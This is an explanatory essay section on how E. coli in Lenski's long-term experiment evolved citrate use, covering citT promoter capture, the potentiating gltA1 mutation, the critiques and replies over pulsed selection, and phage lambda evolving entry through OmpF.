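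Clones that share a mutation usually inherited it from a common ancestor, so the sequences also show how the clones are related. Ara−3 had split into several branches before generation 20,000. One disappeared after generation 15,000, but three others, C1, C2 and C3, coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the first Cit+ cell arose in C3. Perhaps no branch gained enough of an advantage to displace the others, or they fed on slightly different things, such as each other's waste products. Two clones from the same generation could therefore have very different histories, so a clone's generation only roughly predicts its potential to evolve citrate use.

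### A silent gene gains a working promoter

A cell reads a gene only if the gene has an active promoter, a stretch of DNA in front of it where reading starts. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but its promoter is inactive when oxygen is present. Blount and colleagues found at least two end-to-end copies of a 2,933-base segment containing *citT* in all nine Cit+ genomes and in none of the 20 other genomes. They also tested for this duplication in more clones from generations 33,000 to 40,000, and found it in all 33 Cit+ clones and none of the 27 Cit− clones.

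The segment starts near the end of one gene, *citG*, and stops just inside another, *rnk*, so it includes the promoter of *rnk*.

| Genome | Order of the genes |
|---|---|
| Ancestor | *citG*, *citT*, *rna*, *rnk* |
| After the duplication | *citG*, *citT*, *rna*, start of *rnk* joined to end of *citG*, *citT*, *rna*, *rnk* |

The duplication placed the *rnk* promoter in front of the second copy of *citT*. That promoter is active when oxygen is present, so the cell began to make the transporter. The first copy of *citT* stayed silent. This kind of mutation, known as promoter capture, gave the cell a new ability without changing the transporter.

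To test this explanation, the team linked each promoter region to genes that make cells glow. The original *citT* region produced no light above background in the ancestor or in two evolved clones, while the *rnk* region produced light in all three. The new combination was much weaker than *rnk* alone, but it produced small bursts of light in the evolved clones around the time growth stopped.

The team then inserted the *rnk* promoter in front of the single *citT* gene of a potentiated Cit− clone from generation 32,000, which made the clone weakly Cit+. They also isolated 13 Cit− descendants of a Cit+ clone, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

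### Why the first version was weak and how it improved

The engineered clone did not begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and then grew only briefly and inconsistently, whereas transfers in the long-term experiment occur every 24 hours. With daily transfers, the clone still had a 1.0% advantage over its parent (P = 0.013), presumably because it gained a little from citrate without really growing on it. A lineage with a constant 1% advantage that started as one of the five million cells in a daily transfer would need about 2,200 generations to reach half the population.

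The weak promoter is one reason for the small benefit. Another is that for each citrate molecule the transporter brings in, it exports a molecule of succinate or a similar compound, which the cell needs for growth. Citrate has six carbon atoms and succinate has four, so the cell gains only two carbon atoms per exchange and can run short of succinate.

Extra copies of the segment strengthened the trait. Each copy adds another *citT* gene with an active promoter, and repeated segments gain and lose copies easily when cells recombine their DNA. Early Cit+ genomes had several arrangements, including one with nine copies in a row. Blount and colleagues also gave the same potentiated clone many copies of the promoter and *citT* on a plasmid. The clone then switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew about as well as a Cit+ clone from generation 33,000. They concluded that extra copies could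 explain why the population expanded.

They also found a mutation near *dctA*, a gene for a protein that imports succinate, but doubted that it had caused the expansion. Only one of the two Cit+ clones from generation 33,000 had the mutation, and the clone without it grew better on citrate. Later experiments pointed to a much larger role for *dctA*. *Unpacking the past* (Dambrot, 2014) reports that Erik Quandt, Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues started with a Cit+ clone that had more than 70 mutations and repeatedly transferred parts of its genome into the ancestral strain. In each round they kept only cells that grew well on citrate, so mutations that weren't needed for this growth tended to be lost. Only the *citT* and *dctA* mutations remained in every final strain, and adding just those two to the ancestor produced strong growth on citrate.

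The *dctA* mutation makes up for the loss of succinate, which the cell exports in exchange for citrate. The protein encoded by *dctA* brings succinate back into the cell, using energy stored as a difference in hydrogen ions across the cell membrane. The cell can then exchange the same succinate for more citrate.

The two findings are compatible if there was more than one way to improve the trait. The clone that grew better without the *dctA* mutation had nine copies of the segment, so a large amount of transporter may have compensated for the loss of succinate. But that clone belonged to a side branch. The *dctA* clone was closer to the lineage that took over the population, and later Cit+ genomes stabilized at four copies, so *dctA* was probably more important in the long run.

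Refinement continued after Cit+ cells became common. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020, *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*) founded 24 new populations from Cit+ clones and let half of them evolve for 2,500 generations with citrate as the only food. Growth on citrate generally became faster, but many cells still died, and some evolved clones were less fit than their ancestors.

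### Where the potentiated clones sat on the family tree

Potentiation is harder to trace because only the replays could show which clones were potentiated. Thirteen of the 270 clones had produced Cit+ mutants. Blount and colleagues used ten mutations that differ between branches to place as many of the replayed clones as possible on the family tree.

| Branch | Clones placed | Clones that had produced Cit+ mutants | Share |
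|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct branch | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| C1 | 55 | 2 | 4% |
| C2 | 97 | 2 | 2% |
| C3 | 37 | 8 | 22% |

If the 12 successful clones in the three surviving branches had been spread at random, about two would have belonged to C3. A random split would be as uneven as the real one about 3 times in 10,000 (P = 0.0003). Even a potentiated clone rarely becomes Cit+, so many of the other 29 C3 clones may have been potentiated too, and the 22% figure is not an estimate of the potentiated share.

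The team inferred at least two potentiating mutations. One arose before the three branches separated, since all three contained clones that evolved citrate use, while the ancestor and early clones did not. Another arose in C3 and made citrate use even more likely to evolve there.

The evidence for the second mutation is much stronger. Only 4 of the 152 clones from C1 and C2 combined succeeded (2.6%). The replays included 60 evolved clones from generation 15,000 or earlier. If each had the same 2.6% chance, there would be about a 20% chance that none would succeed. Researchers also tested the ancestor extensively without finding a mutant, which supports an early change, but C1 and C2 could instead have acquired separate mutations with similar effects.

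### A better background or an easier duplication?

Identifying the *citT* mutation let the team test whether potentiation worked through epistasis or by making the duplication more likely, which they call physical promotion. If physical promotion were the whole explanation, *citT* with its new promoter should work equally well in every strain when researchers add it to the cells. Under epistasis, it should work better in potentiated cells.

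Blount and colleagues first tried to insert a single copy into the ancestor's chromosome, but several attempts failed. They had to identify successful insertions by testing for citrate use, and a single copy might have produced too little to detect. They therefore put the many-copy plasmid into the ancestor and into one clone from each branch. All four strains grew on citrate, but the ancestor and the C1 and C2 clones did so only after long delays, reached low densities and varied widely between replicates. The C3 clone grew much faster and more consistently.

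This is good evidence of epistasis, although the experiment tested only one clone per branch and gave the cells far more copies of *citT* than the first Cit+ cells had. The C1 clone had also produced a Cit+ mutant in the replays, yet it grew poorly with the plasmid. The result therefore helps explain why C3 had more potential than the other branches, but not why C1 and C2 had any.

The team also examined 19 Cit+ mutants from the replays and related experiments. If an earlier change had made one particular duplication easier, most of the mutants should have had that duplication or one very like it. All 19 had mutations that affected *citT*, but of many kinds:

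- Eight had duplications similar to the original, no two with the same boundaries. Seven used the *rnk* promoter and one used the promoter of *rna*.
- Six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near the end of *citG*. This piece, called IS3, carries its own promoter.
- Two had much larger duplications.
- One had a large inversion that put *citT* and its neighbours behind the promoter of an unrelated gene.
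- One had a deletion that probably created a new promoter.
- One had another change affecting *citT*.

A novelty can thus depend on history even when many different mutations can produce it. The exact duplication in Ara−3 may have been extremely unlikely, but the relevant probability is that of any mutation that switches on *citT* when oxygen is present.

The late appearance of many Cit+ colonies in the replays had suggested that a second mutation occurred on the plates. For four of the mutants, the team could compare the complete genome with that of the Cit− parent. Each had one to three other mutations, but no gene was mutated in more than one of them, and none of the mutations had an obvious connection to citrate. These genomes therefore provide no clear evidence that a second mutation was necessary.

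Blount and colleagues consider the evidence for epistasis compelling but do not exclude physical promotion. An earlier mutation could have made the genome, or the region around *citT*, more prone to rearrangements of all kinds, including insertions of mobile DNA. The variety of mutations is evidence against a bias towards one duplication, but not against a general increase in rearrangements. Both mechanisms may have contributed.

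### A mutation that helped and later got in the way

In 2012, the team's main candidate for a potentiating mutation was a change in the regulatory gene *arcB* in C3, but they repeatedly tried and failed to move it between strains. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues had more success with *gltA* in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015). This gene encodes citrate synthase, the enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. The reaction feeds a cycle that supplies energy and raw materials for growth, including succinate.

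Every Cit+ clone had the *gltA1* mutation in the gene for citrate synthase, and so did earlier Cit− clones from C3. NADH, a product of the citric acid cycle, normally inhibits this enzyme as NADH accumulates. The mutation increased the amount of NADH needed for the same inhibition about 18-fold, so more carbon could flow into the cycle.

The *gltA1* mutation probably spread because it improved growth on acetate, which *E. coli* releases while growing on glucose and consumes afterwards. Quandt and colleagues reversed the mutation in two Cit− clones from generation 25,000 and found that it had raised fitness by about 3.5% in one and had no detectable effect in the other. When they added acetate to the medium, the mutation was beneficial in both. But the mutation alone slowed the ancestor's growth on acetate, so its benefit also depended on earlier mutations.

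To test whether *gltA1* helped citrate use evolve, the team took the earliest known Cit+ clone, from generation 31,500, and a descendant that had lost the *citT* duplication. They reversed *gltA1* in both, giving four strains that differed only in these two mutations. The duplication had little or no effect on fitness when *gltA1* was present, but without *gltA1* it was highly harmful and greatly delayed growth after each transfer.

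Cells without *gltA1* could still use citrate, and when grown alone they reached a slightly higher final density with the duplication than without it. But they would have lost to their competitors long before a mutation such as the one in *dctA* could improve the trait. In this case, potentiation helped cells with the trait survive competition rather than making the trait possible. Quandt and colleagues suggest that the faster cycle replaced the succinate that the new transporter exported. This fits the chemistry, although they did not measure succinate directly.

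Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, later found signs that switching on *citT* was slightly beneficial even in the ancestor. The *gltA1* mutation may therefore have helped to repair a problem that earlier adaptation had created, so citrate use could have depended on *gltA1* even if the population had not evolved steadily toward it.

The mutation also nearly disappeared. Quandt and colleagues detected it in the population at generation 25,000, but by generation 30,000 it had fallen below their detection limit, which was somewhere between 1% and 5%. It became common again only when the strongly Cit+ cells did, and by generation 33,500 nearly every cell had it. As in Avida, replays from single clones do not capture the risk of losing the mutation.

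Once cells could use citrate efficiently, *gltA1* became harmful. Cells that import large amounts of citrate have little need to make more, and making it uses up compounds they need for other processes. In strains built from the ancestor with the *dctA* mutation and a *citT* plasmid, adding *gltA1* delayed and slowed growth. Adding a second *gltA* mutation more than reversed this effect, but the same mutation was harmful in cells without access to citrate.

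Evolution in the flask followed the same pattern. From generation 33,000 on, second mutations in or next to *gltA* arose repeatedly in separate Cit+ lineages, and eight of them each reached at least 5% of the population. One had taken over by generation 38,000. The second mutations that the team tested reduced the enzyme's activity in different ways. Some restored much of its sensitivity to NADH and made it a less efficient catalyst, while another, from the earlier gene-transfer experiment, cut the gene's output about tenfold. The team concluded that these changes took activity below the ancestral level. Citrate use had first depended on a more active enzyme, but a researcher who compared only the ancestor with a late Cit+ clone might conclude that it required a less active one.

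Mutations in *gltA* may also help explain why Ara−3 differed from the other populations. All twelve populations grew better on acetate by generation 20,000, and 11 of them had mutations in *arcB* or its partner gene *arcA*. But only one of 16 sequenced clones from seven populations other than Ara−3 had a *gltA* mutation. This sample is small, and *gltA1* is only part of the explanation because other potentiating mutations remain unidentified.

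### What the visible step leaves out

The duplication of *citT* is the easiest cause to identify because it distinguishes cells that use citrate from those that do not. Cells can still use citrate after the *gltA1* mutation is reversed, so a search limited to mutations that switch the trait on or off would miss *gltA1*, even though the first Cit+ lineage would probably have died out without it. Such a search would also miss the many older genes the trait relies on.

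Jagdish, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Deep Genetic Basis of a Novel Trait in Escherichia coli*, looked for the genes that *E. coli* needs, besides *citT*, to grow on citrate. They gave the *citT* plasmid to 3,985 strains, each missing one gene that the bacteria can normally live without, and tested whether the strains could grow on citrate. Of these, 111 failed. About a third of the genes missing from the failed strains belong to core metabolism, and many others encode membrane proteins. The number is preliminary, since a strain that grows poorly for unrelated reasons might also fail.

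All twelve populations inherited the same genes from their common ancestor, so having these genes at the start cannot explain why only Ara−3 became Cit+. A single duplication could be enough to make the trait visible because the cell already had almost everything else that growth on citrate requires.

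## Whether citrate use was rare or only weakly selected

The genetic work shows how Ara−3 came to use citrate, but the long delay may have a simpler explanation, which is that the necessary mutations were never especially rare and the experiment's daily routine gave cells that had them almost no advantage. If so, the number of populations that evolved citrate use, one in twelve, would depend mainly on how Lenski's laboratory feeds its bacteria.

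### Citrate use within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, set out to show that Cit+ mutants are easy to obtain. They took the idea from the Cit+ mutant that the microbiologist Hall obtained by accident in 1982. Hall had been trying to evolve *E. coli* that could grow on phenyl-arabinose, but the cells that began to multiply after 14 days were feeding on the citrate in the medium.

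Van Hofwegen and colleagues call this direct selection because only the mutant can grow. In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, cells with and without the mutation both grow on glucose every day.

The team used three regimes. In the first, citrate was the only food, and the team left a few billion cells in each flask for weeks. In the other two, the medium also contained a little glycerol or glucose, enough for about six generations of growth, and the team transferred 1% of each culture to fresh medium once a week. The glucose concentration was the same as in Lenski's experiment. So was the citrate concentration in some flasks, while others had four times as much citrate.

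| Food besides citrate | Transfers | Independent Cit+ mutants | Days until Cit+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 | up to 43, with one at 134 |
| Glycerol | Weekly | 18 | 19 to 63 |
| Glucose | Weekly | 22 | 31 to 77 |

Most of the 46 mutants came from K-12, a widely used laboratory strain. A version of K-12 without *citT* never became Cit+, and a version without *dctA* did so only once, after 134 days. The team sequenced four Cit+ strains, which trace back to two independent mutants. They found extra copies of *citT* and *dctA* and new promoters in front of *citT*, the same kinds of change as in Ara−3.

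The most relevant flasks held REL606, the ancestral strain of Lenski's experiment, at the original citrate concentration. Within nine weeks, 6 of 12 became Cit+ (95% interval 21% to 79%). Nine weekly transfers amount to about 60 generations, compared with 31,000 in Ara−3, a difference of about 500-fold. Counting generations exaggerates the contrast, because cells transferred weekly spent most of their time starving rather than dividing, but the difference in days of culture is still about 75-fold.

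The REL606 result has two limitations. Only one of the six mutants arose with glucose as the extra food, and the other five with glycerol, so the medium closest to Lenski's was the least productive for his strain. The mutants also used citrate poorly, and the team did not continue the cultures until the trait improved. New Cit+ mutants from all three regimes took four to seven days to start growing in fresh citrate medium. In Lenski's flasks, such cells would be transferred several times before they started growing.

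Van Hofwegen and colleagues' own counts contradict their conclusion that Cit+ mutants arise readily regardless of strain. At the original citrate concentration, 15 of 16 K-12 flasks succeeded, compared with 10 of 24 flasks of REL606 and another B strain. If strain made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments. The comparison is rough because the strains also differed in how often they succeeded on each food, but REL606 has a known disadvantage. It lacks five base pairs in the regulatory gene *dcuS*, which prevents it from making the succinate importer that *dctA* encodes, so it needs an extra mutation before it can use citrate efficiently.

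This handicap is one of four reasons the team gives for the long delay in Lenski's experiment. Extra copies of *citT* are a burden during growth on glucose, so daily transfers tend to eliminate them. Newly Cit+ cells start growing too slowly to compete with cells that have adapted to glucose. Glucose also switches off *dctA*, so even a cell with a working version can recover succinate only briefly each day.

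They also argue that the waiting time was predictable. They expect about one cell in 10¹⁴ to acquire both the *citT* and the *dctA* changes, and they describe this as almost exactly the number of cells that Lenski screened. By generation 31,000, each flask had produced about 2 × 10¹² cells, and all twelve about 3 × 10¹³, which is within a factor of four of their figure. But their calculation assumes that a cell acquires both mutations with no selection in between. In Ara−3 the *citT* duplication came first, and descendants of the cell that carried it had many generations to acquire the *dctA* mutation, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

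### Selection in short pulses

*Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, developed the point about daily transfers into an alternative to historical contingency. Each day in Lenski's flasks begins with growth on glucose, when being able to use citrate doesn't help. Once the glucose runs out, a cell that can use citrate has an advantage until the next transfer, so selection for citrate use lasts less than a day at a time.

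They think the first step is a duplication of the whole region around *citT*, which happens often. Dense cultures often run low on oxygen, which might switch the normal *citT* promoter on slightly, so cells with extra copies could take up a little citrate without a new promoter. As these cells multiply and gain more copies, a rare rearrangement has more chances to put *citT* behind an active promoter. Under continuous selection, each stage leads to the next. Roth and others had proposed a similar model for bacteria that regain the ability to use the sugar lactose.

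Duplications are unstable, however, with a typical loss rate of 1% per cell per generation according to Roth and Maisnier-Patin. Over the 6.6 generations between daily transfers, about 6% of the cells with a duplication would lose it, and carrying it would make the rest less fit. Growth on citrate has to make up for both effects. In the weekly regime of Van Hofwegen and colleagues, the losses per cycle are about the same, but the cells have roughly nine times as long to benefit from citrate. A duplication that slowly disappears under daily transfers could therefore spread under weekly ones.

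This is a plausible account of why longer starvation helps, but parts of it fit Lenski's flasks poorly. Measurements in the related bacterium *Salmonella* show that a given region is typically duplicated in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 cells. A daily transfer of five million cells would include hundreds or thousands of cells with the duplication, so the transfer seriously hinders only the rarer steps that follow. Lenski's cultures are also dilute, and Blount and colleagues had detected no activity from the original *citT* promoter region.

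The larger difficulty is that every clone in the first replay experiment experienced the same pulsed selection, yet only clones from generation 30,500 or later became Cit+. Pulsed selection may make success unlikely for all clones, but it does not explain why later clones did better than earlier ones. Later clones also did better in the other two replay experiments, which used plates with citrate and no glucose, so that selection was continuous. The commentary therefore does not overturn the evidence for an effect of history, though it offers a good reason why even the late clones succeeded so rarely.

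Roth and Maisnier-Patin also describe potentiation as a neutral first step that the pulse model would make unnecessary. But the *gltA1* mutation, which Quandt and colleagues identified as potentiating, was not neutral in every clone. Roth and Maisnier-Patin accept that their model doesn't contradict the evidence for this mutation.

### The reply

Blount and Lenski answered on Lenski's blog in *On the Evolution of Citrate Use*, which Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They did not dispute the data, which they thought confirmed much of their own work. The new mutants had rearrangements involving *citT*, citrate use still took weeks or longer to evolve, and the choice of strain affected both how often it evolved and how well the mutants grew.

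They pointed out that their own replay experiments had already produced Cit+ mutants within weeks when the clone had the right genetic background and grew on citrate plates. They also argued that because the long-term experiment never aimed to evolve citrate use, faster evolution under other conditions did not make the trait any less rare in Lenski's flasks. In a comment below the *Sandwalk* post, Lenski attributed the difference in speed to a different selective environment and, in most cases, a different starting genotype.

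The second point is correct but does not answer the criticism, which was about why citrate use was rare. A different starting genotype also does not explain the six REL606 flasks. Blount had earlier found no Cit+ mutant among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestral strain, more than the twelve REL606 flasks are likely to have produced in nine weeks. One possible explanation is that the weekly supply of glycerol or glucose kept very weak mutants alive and let them multiply until they acquired further mutations, whereas a mutant on a citrate plate had to form a visible colony without that supply. Differences in the medium may also have contributed. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods side by side with the same strain.

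Much of the public argument was about whether new genetic information had evolved, rather than how rare citrate use was. Van Hofwegen and colleagues wrote that none had, because *citT* and *dctA* already existed, and that the result suggested *E. coli* has a more limited capacity to evolve than biologists assume. Their coauthor Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Blount and Lenski replied that by this standard a new book contains no new information, since it uses old letters and words. They argued that a genome that lets an organism live on a new food holds information about how to survive that the old genome lacked. The conclusion about limited capacity is also odd, because the same paper reports that a new ability evolved in dozens of flasks within weeks.

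In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a news report for *The Scientist*, Taylor called the debate more about semantics than science. That is fair for "information", and for the related question of whether Cit+ cells count as a new species. It is less fair for contingency, because an experiment can show whether earlier mutations changed the prospects of a Cit+ cell in Lenski's flasks. Still, the word's double meaning causes some of the trouble, as Zion and colleagues point out. Van Hofwegen and colleagues mostly argued that citrate use was not an unlikely event, while the replay experiments were evidence that it depended on earlier events.

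### Putting the active gene into older cells

In 2018, Leon and colleagues asked what would have happened if the *citT* mutation had arisen earlier. They used a single active copy, as in the first Cit+ cells, rather than a many-copy plasmid. The original duplication is hard to build into a chromosome because it collapses easily, so the team inserted *citT* with the *rnk* promoter in place of the genes for using lactose. A control for each strain received only the antibiotic-resistance gene that accompanied the insert.

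They then grew the two versions of each strain together for three days, with the same medium and daily transfers as in Lenski's experiment, and measured which one increased. This showed how weak citrate use affected fitness under the conditions in dispute.

A direct check supported the method. The natural duplication gave the earliest known Cit+ clone a 2.2% advantage over a descendant that had lost it, and inserting the artificial version into that descendant gave a 2.4% advantage. In the ancestral strain, the insert gave an advantage of about 1.0% (one-tailed P = 0.033), close to the smallest effect that such competitions can detect.

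Surprisingly, the active gene was harmful in 11 of 23 other clones from the history of Ara−3, and in five it reduced fitness by more than 20%. Leon and colleagues call such genetic backgrounds anti-potentiated. Two of the worst affected clones took much longer to start growing after each transfer, although they reached a higher final density when grown alone.

Some of these clones belonged to side branches with their own mutations. To reconstruct the main line that led to Cit+, the team sequenced 20 more clones, built a more detailed family tree, and grouped neighbouring clones in which the insert had similar effects.

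| Clones on or near the main line | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and two early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

Each group contains only three or four clones, and other changes may have gone unnoticed between the sampled generations. The drop in the middle is still clear, because its interval does not overlap with any of the others. The first and last groups overlap considerably, so the experiment gives little reason to think that weak citrate use became much more beneficial than it had been at the start. These results fit poorly with the simplest version of potentiation, in which history steadily prepares the genome for the trait. They also fit poorly with the view that history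 was irrelevant, because for thousands of generations the first step towards the trait would have reduced fitness.

The team also tested whether other bacteria in the population made citrate use advantageous, for example by releasing useful waste products. They mixed the Cit+ and Cit− versions of a late clone into a sample of the population from generation 31,000, where they together made up about 1% of the cells. The Cit+ version had a 0.9% advantage, if anything smaller than in a direct competition.

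### Competition from better mutations

Even if active *citT* was slightly beneficial in the ancestor, it could have failed to spread, because a mutation in an asexual population competes with every other beneficial mutation that arises at about the same time. Two mutations in different cells cannot combine in one genome unless one of them arises again in the other lineage, so the lineage with the larger advantage usually displaces the rest. Biologists call this clonal interference.

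A lineage that starts as one of five million transferred cells needs about 1,300 generations to reach half of the population if it has a constant advantage of 1.7%, and about 450 if the advantage is 5%. If two such lineages compete in the same population, the slower one starts to decline once the faster one dominates. It is then less fit than the average cell, even though it is still fitter than its own ancestor.

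Leon and colleagues used two models to estimate how large an advantage successful mutations had at different times. In one, a lineage has accumulated about 0.135√t beneficial mutations by generation t, and its fitness relative to the ancestor is

W(t) = (1 + 0.00611t)^0.0842.

(The paper swaps the two constants in this formula. As printed, the formula would make fitness rise by only about 5% in 50,000 generations.) The typical gain from a winning mutation is the difference in fitness between one beneficial mutation and the next. By this calculation, the gain was about 5% of the ancestor's fitness around generation 500, 2.3% around generation 5,500 and 1.1% around generation 29,000.

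At first, the *citT* mutation competed poorly because many other mutations gave larger gains by improving growth on glucose. Some of these needed only a single-base change or the loss of a gene, which happen more often than the particular rearrangements that activate *citT*. A Cit+ cell might still have succeeded by hitchhiking with a better mutation, but genome sequences suggest that this was rare, especially early in the experiment. By generation 29,000, the population had used up most of its easy improvements, and a gain of 2.4% was more than twice that of a typical winning mutation. A Cit+ lineage could then survive long enough to acquire the *dctA* mutation and grow strongly on citrate.

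Starvation removes this obstacle because, when citrate is the only food, a cell that cannot use it does not divide at all, so even very slow growth is a large advantage. A delay of several days is tolerable when nobody transfers the culture, and a mutation that improves growth on glucose is useless. Leon and colleagues therefore expect that under these conditions activating *citT* would be beneficial in any genetic background, which would hide the effects they measured.

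The weekly regime of Van Hofwegen and colleagues included glucose or glycerol, but it usually lasted only about 60 generations. Even a lineage with a 10% growth advantage on glucose would need more than 200 generations to rise from one cell in five million to half of the population, so the experiment ended before this kind of competition could matter.

Masking by starvation cannot be complete, however, because the citrate plates in the replay experiments also starved the cells, and later clones still produced more Cit+ mutants. Part of the reason may be that C3, the most successful branch, grew faster on citrate when given the gene on a plasmid, so its mutants were more likely to form visible colonies. The rearrangements that produce the *citT* mutation could also have become more frequent in later clones. The insertion experiment cannot test this, because the researchers supplied the mutation.

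### How adaptation can block a novelty

A population can become fitter while losing access to a novelty, as happened in the middle period. The first mutation that Leon and colleagues suspect of contributing to this loss is in *nadR*, a gene that limits production of the molecules NAD and NADH. It arose before generation 10,000, on the branch where active *citT* became harmful. Deleting *nadR* benefits the ancestor in Lenski's medium, probably by speeding up its use of glucose. But NADH also regulates enzymes of central metabolism, including citrate synthase, so the mutation may have made the cell less able to replace the succinate that the CitT transporter exports.

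Later mutations may have repaired the damage. The *gltA1* mutation and a change in the regulatory gene *arcB* both arose on the branch where the effect of *citT* returned to about zero. A mutation near genes for making certain amino acids arose between about generations 27,000 and 29,000, when the effect became positive. The evidence is direct only for *gltA1*, whose removal from the earliest Cit+ clone made the duplication highly harmful. The other two are candidates because of their timing and known functions, but further mutations occurred on the same branches.

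All twelve populations acquired mutations in the candidate gene *nadR*. If these mutations do block citrate use, they may have blocked it in the other eleven populations too, and shared adaptation to glucose would help explain why those populations remained Cit−. Even so, through generation 50,000, no population had deleted *citT* or *dctA*, and competition from more beneficial mutations had weakened in all of them. Leon and colleagues think that any of them could still become Cit+ if later mutations adjust their metabolism in the right way.

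### One trait, several frequencies

Van Hofwegen and colleagues were right that *E. coli* does not need the 31,000 generations that passed before citrate use appeared to acquire the mutations. Roth and Maisnier-Patin were right that short pulses of selection made a weak version of the trait hard to keep, and Lenski's group was right that, under that regime, earlier mutations changed a lineage's chance of success. These claims are compatible because the probability of evolving citrate use depends on the starting genotype, the selection regime, and how well a cell must use citrate to count as Cit+. The ancestral strain evolved strong growth on citrate in one of twelve flasks with daily transfers and weak growth in six of twelve with weekly transfers.

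A flask in Lenski's experiment could turn cloudy only if a *citT* mutation occurred, the cells carrying it survived competition, and at least one of their descendants acquired a mutation that improved the trait. If any of these steps was improbable, few flasks would turn cloudy. Weakly Cit+ cells may well have arisen and died out in several of the twelve flasks without anyone noticing.

The frozen samples could be used to vary history and transfer regime in the same experiment. Van Hofwegen and colleagues suggested reviving samples of different ages from all twelve populations and starving them for longer periods. If history mainly affected survival under daily transfers, clones of all ages should become Cit+ about equally often under weekly transfers. If late clones of Ara−3 still became Cit+ more often, their history must also have affected how often the mutation arises or how well cells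 with the mutation grow on citrate.

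## Phage lambda: about a quarter of 96 populations evolved a new way into the cell

Only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved citrate use, so researchers had no second success to compare it with. *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation in phage lambda* (Meyer, Dobias and colleagues, 2012) describes a novelty that evolves much more often. The researchers grew phage lambda, a virus, together with *E. coli* in 96 replicate populations, and in 24 of them the virus evolved a new way of entering the cell.

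Lambda (λ) is a bacteriophage, or phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Its tail protein J attaches to LamB, a protein that forms channels in the cell's outer membrane. The phage then injects its DNA, multiplies inside the cell and bursts it. The host bacterium was Lenski's ancestral strain, REL606.

*Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* (Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer, 2016) describes how the researchers transferred 1% of each culture, phage and bacteria together, to fresh medium every day for 20 days and froze a sample of the rest. The bacteria soon evolved partial resistance through mutations in *malT*, a gene that promotes the production of LamB. By day 8, cells with little LamB had almost taken over in all 96 flasks. In 24 flasks, the phage then evolved the ability to enter through another channel protein, OmpF. This took 12 days on average, with a range of 9 to 18.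 Biologists had studied λ intensively for decades without seeing it use OmpF.

The 95% interval for 24 of 96 populations is about 17% to 35%. The frequency also seems reproducible. Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022) report in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* that Meyer's laboratory has twice repeated the experiment with twelve populations, and that three succeeded each time.

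### Four mutations that work only together

All the phages that could use OmpF had mutations in the same four small regions of the *J* gene. Because 24 populations evolved this ability independently, the mutations that matter stand out by recurring across populations. In the single Cit+ population, any earlier mutation might have contributed.

Phages with only three of the four mutations could not infect cells through OmpF. Later gene-editing experiments refined this rule. According to Gupta and colleagues, three of the mutations are nearly always the same, but the fourth can be any of many mutations in *J*.

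Meyer estimated that all four mutations had roughly a one in a thousand trillion trillion (10²⁷) chance of arising at once (The New York Times, 2012). Gupta and colleagues put each phage population at about 6 billion and the experiment at no more than about 960 generations. All 96 flasks together would then have produced around 6 × 10¹⁴ phages, so the chance that even one acquired all four mutations at once was less than one in a trillion. The mutations must have accumulated one or two at a time, and the first ones must have spread for some reason other than letting the phage use OmpF.

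To find that reason, Burmeister and colleagues took one phage from each of six successful populations, sampled four days before OmpF use first appeared there. Each had only one or two of the four necessary mutations, along with others in *J*. All six attached to LamB on normal bacteria much faster than the ancestral phage did. In competition, all six were fitter than the ancestor on resistant bacteria, and four were also fitter on normal ones. The early mutations therefore spread because they helped the phage use LamB, its original receptor, which had become scarce.

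As with EQU in Avida, the new trait evolved through intermediates that were useful for something else, but here no researcher had assigned a reward to them. The six phages all came from populations that evolved the trait, so they help explain how it could evolve but not why it did not in the other 72.

### How the host changed which mutations were favoured

Resistance made LamB scarce, so it might have strengthened selection for the *J* mutations. Of the six phages, four had a larger advantage on resistant bacteria than on normal ones, one had a larger advantage on normal bacteria, and one had about the same advantage on both.

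Gupta and colleagues tested many more phages. They chose ten *J* mutations that had repeatedly evolved on the way to OmpF use and used gene editing to build 671 of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations. They could measure the fitness of 580 combinations on normal bacteria and 131 on resistant ones. The mutations often changed one another's effects on fitness, and for 21 of the 45 possible pairs this epistasis depended on which bacteria the phage infected.

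The team then used these measurements to simulate evolution. In some simulations the phage evolved with one type of bacteria throughout, while in others it started with normal bacteria and later switched to resistant ones. OmpF use evolved more often under all nine switching schedules than with either type alone, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. The simulations involve much guesswork, because 87% of the fitness values for resistant bacteria were missing and the team filled them in from similar genotypes. The result still held up when they checked for the effect of this procedure.

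The history of one successful population supports the simulations. The team sequenced the *J* genes of 66 phages from its frozen samples and competed phages from successive stages against each other. The first mutation became common within a day and was beneficial only on normal bacteria. The second was beneficial only on resistant bacteria. The version with five mutations, which used OmpF, also beat the version with two only on resistant bacteria.

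The phage also affected the bacteria's evolution. Resistant bacteria had no significant advantage over normal ones against the ancestral phage, which infected cells poorly, but they had a clear advantage once the phage carried *J* mutations. So the phage first became better at infecting normal cells, which favoured resistant bacteria, and resistance in turn favoured phages with further *J* mutations. Burmeister and colleagues mention experiments with digital hosts and parasites in which coevolution also favoured more complex traits.

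### Replays that skipped a step

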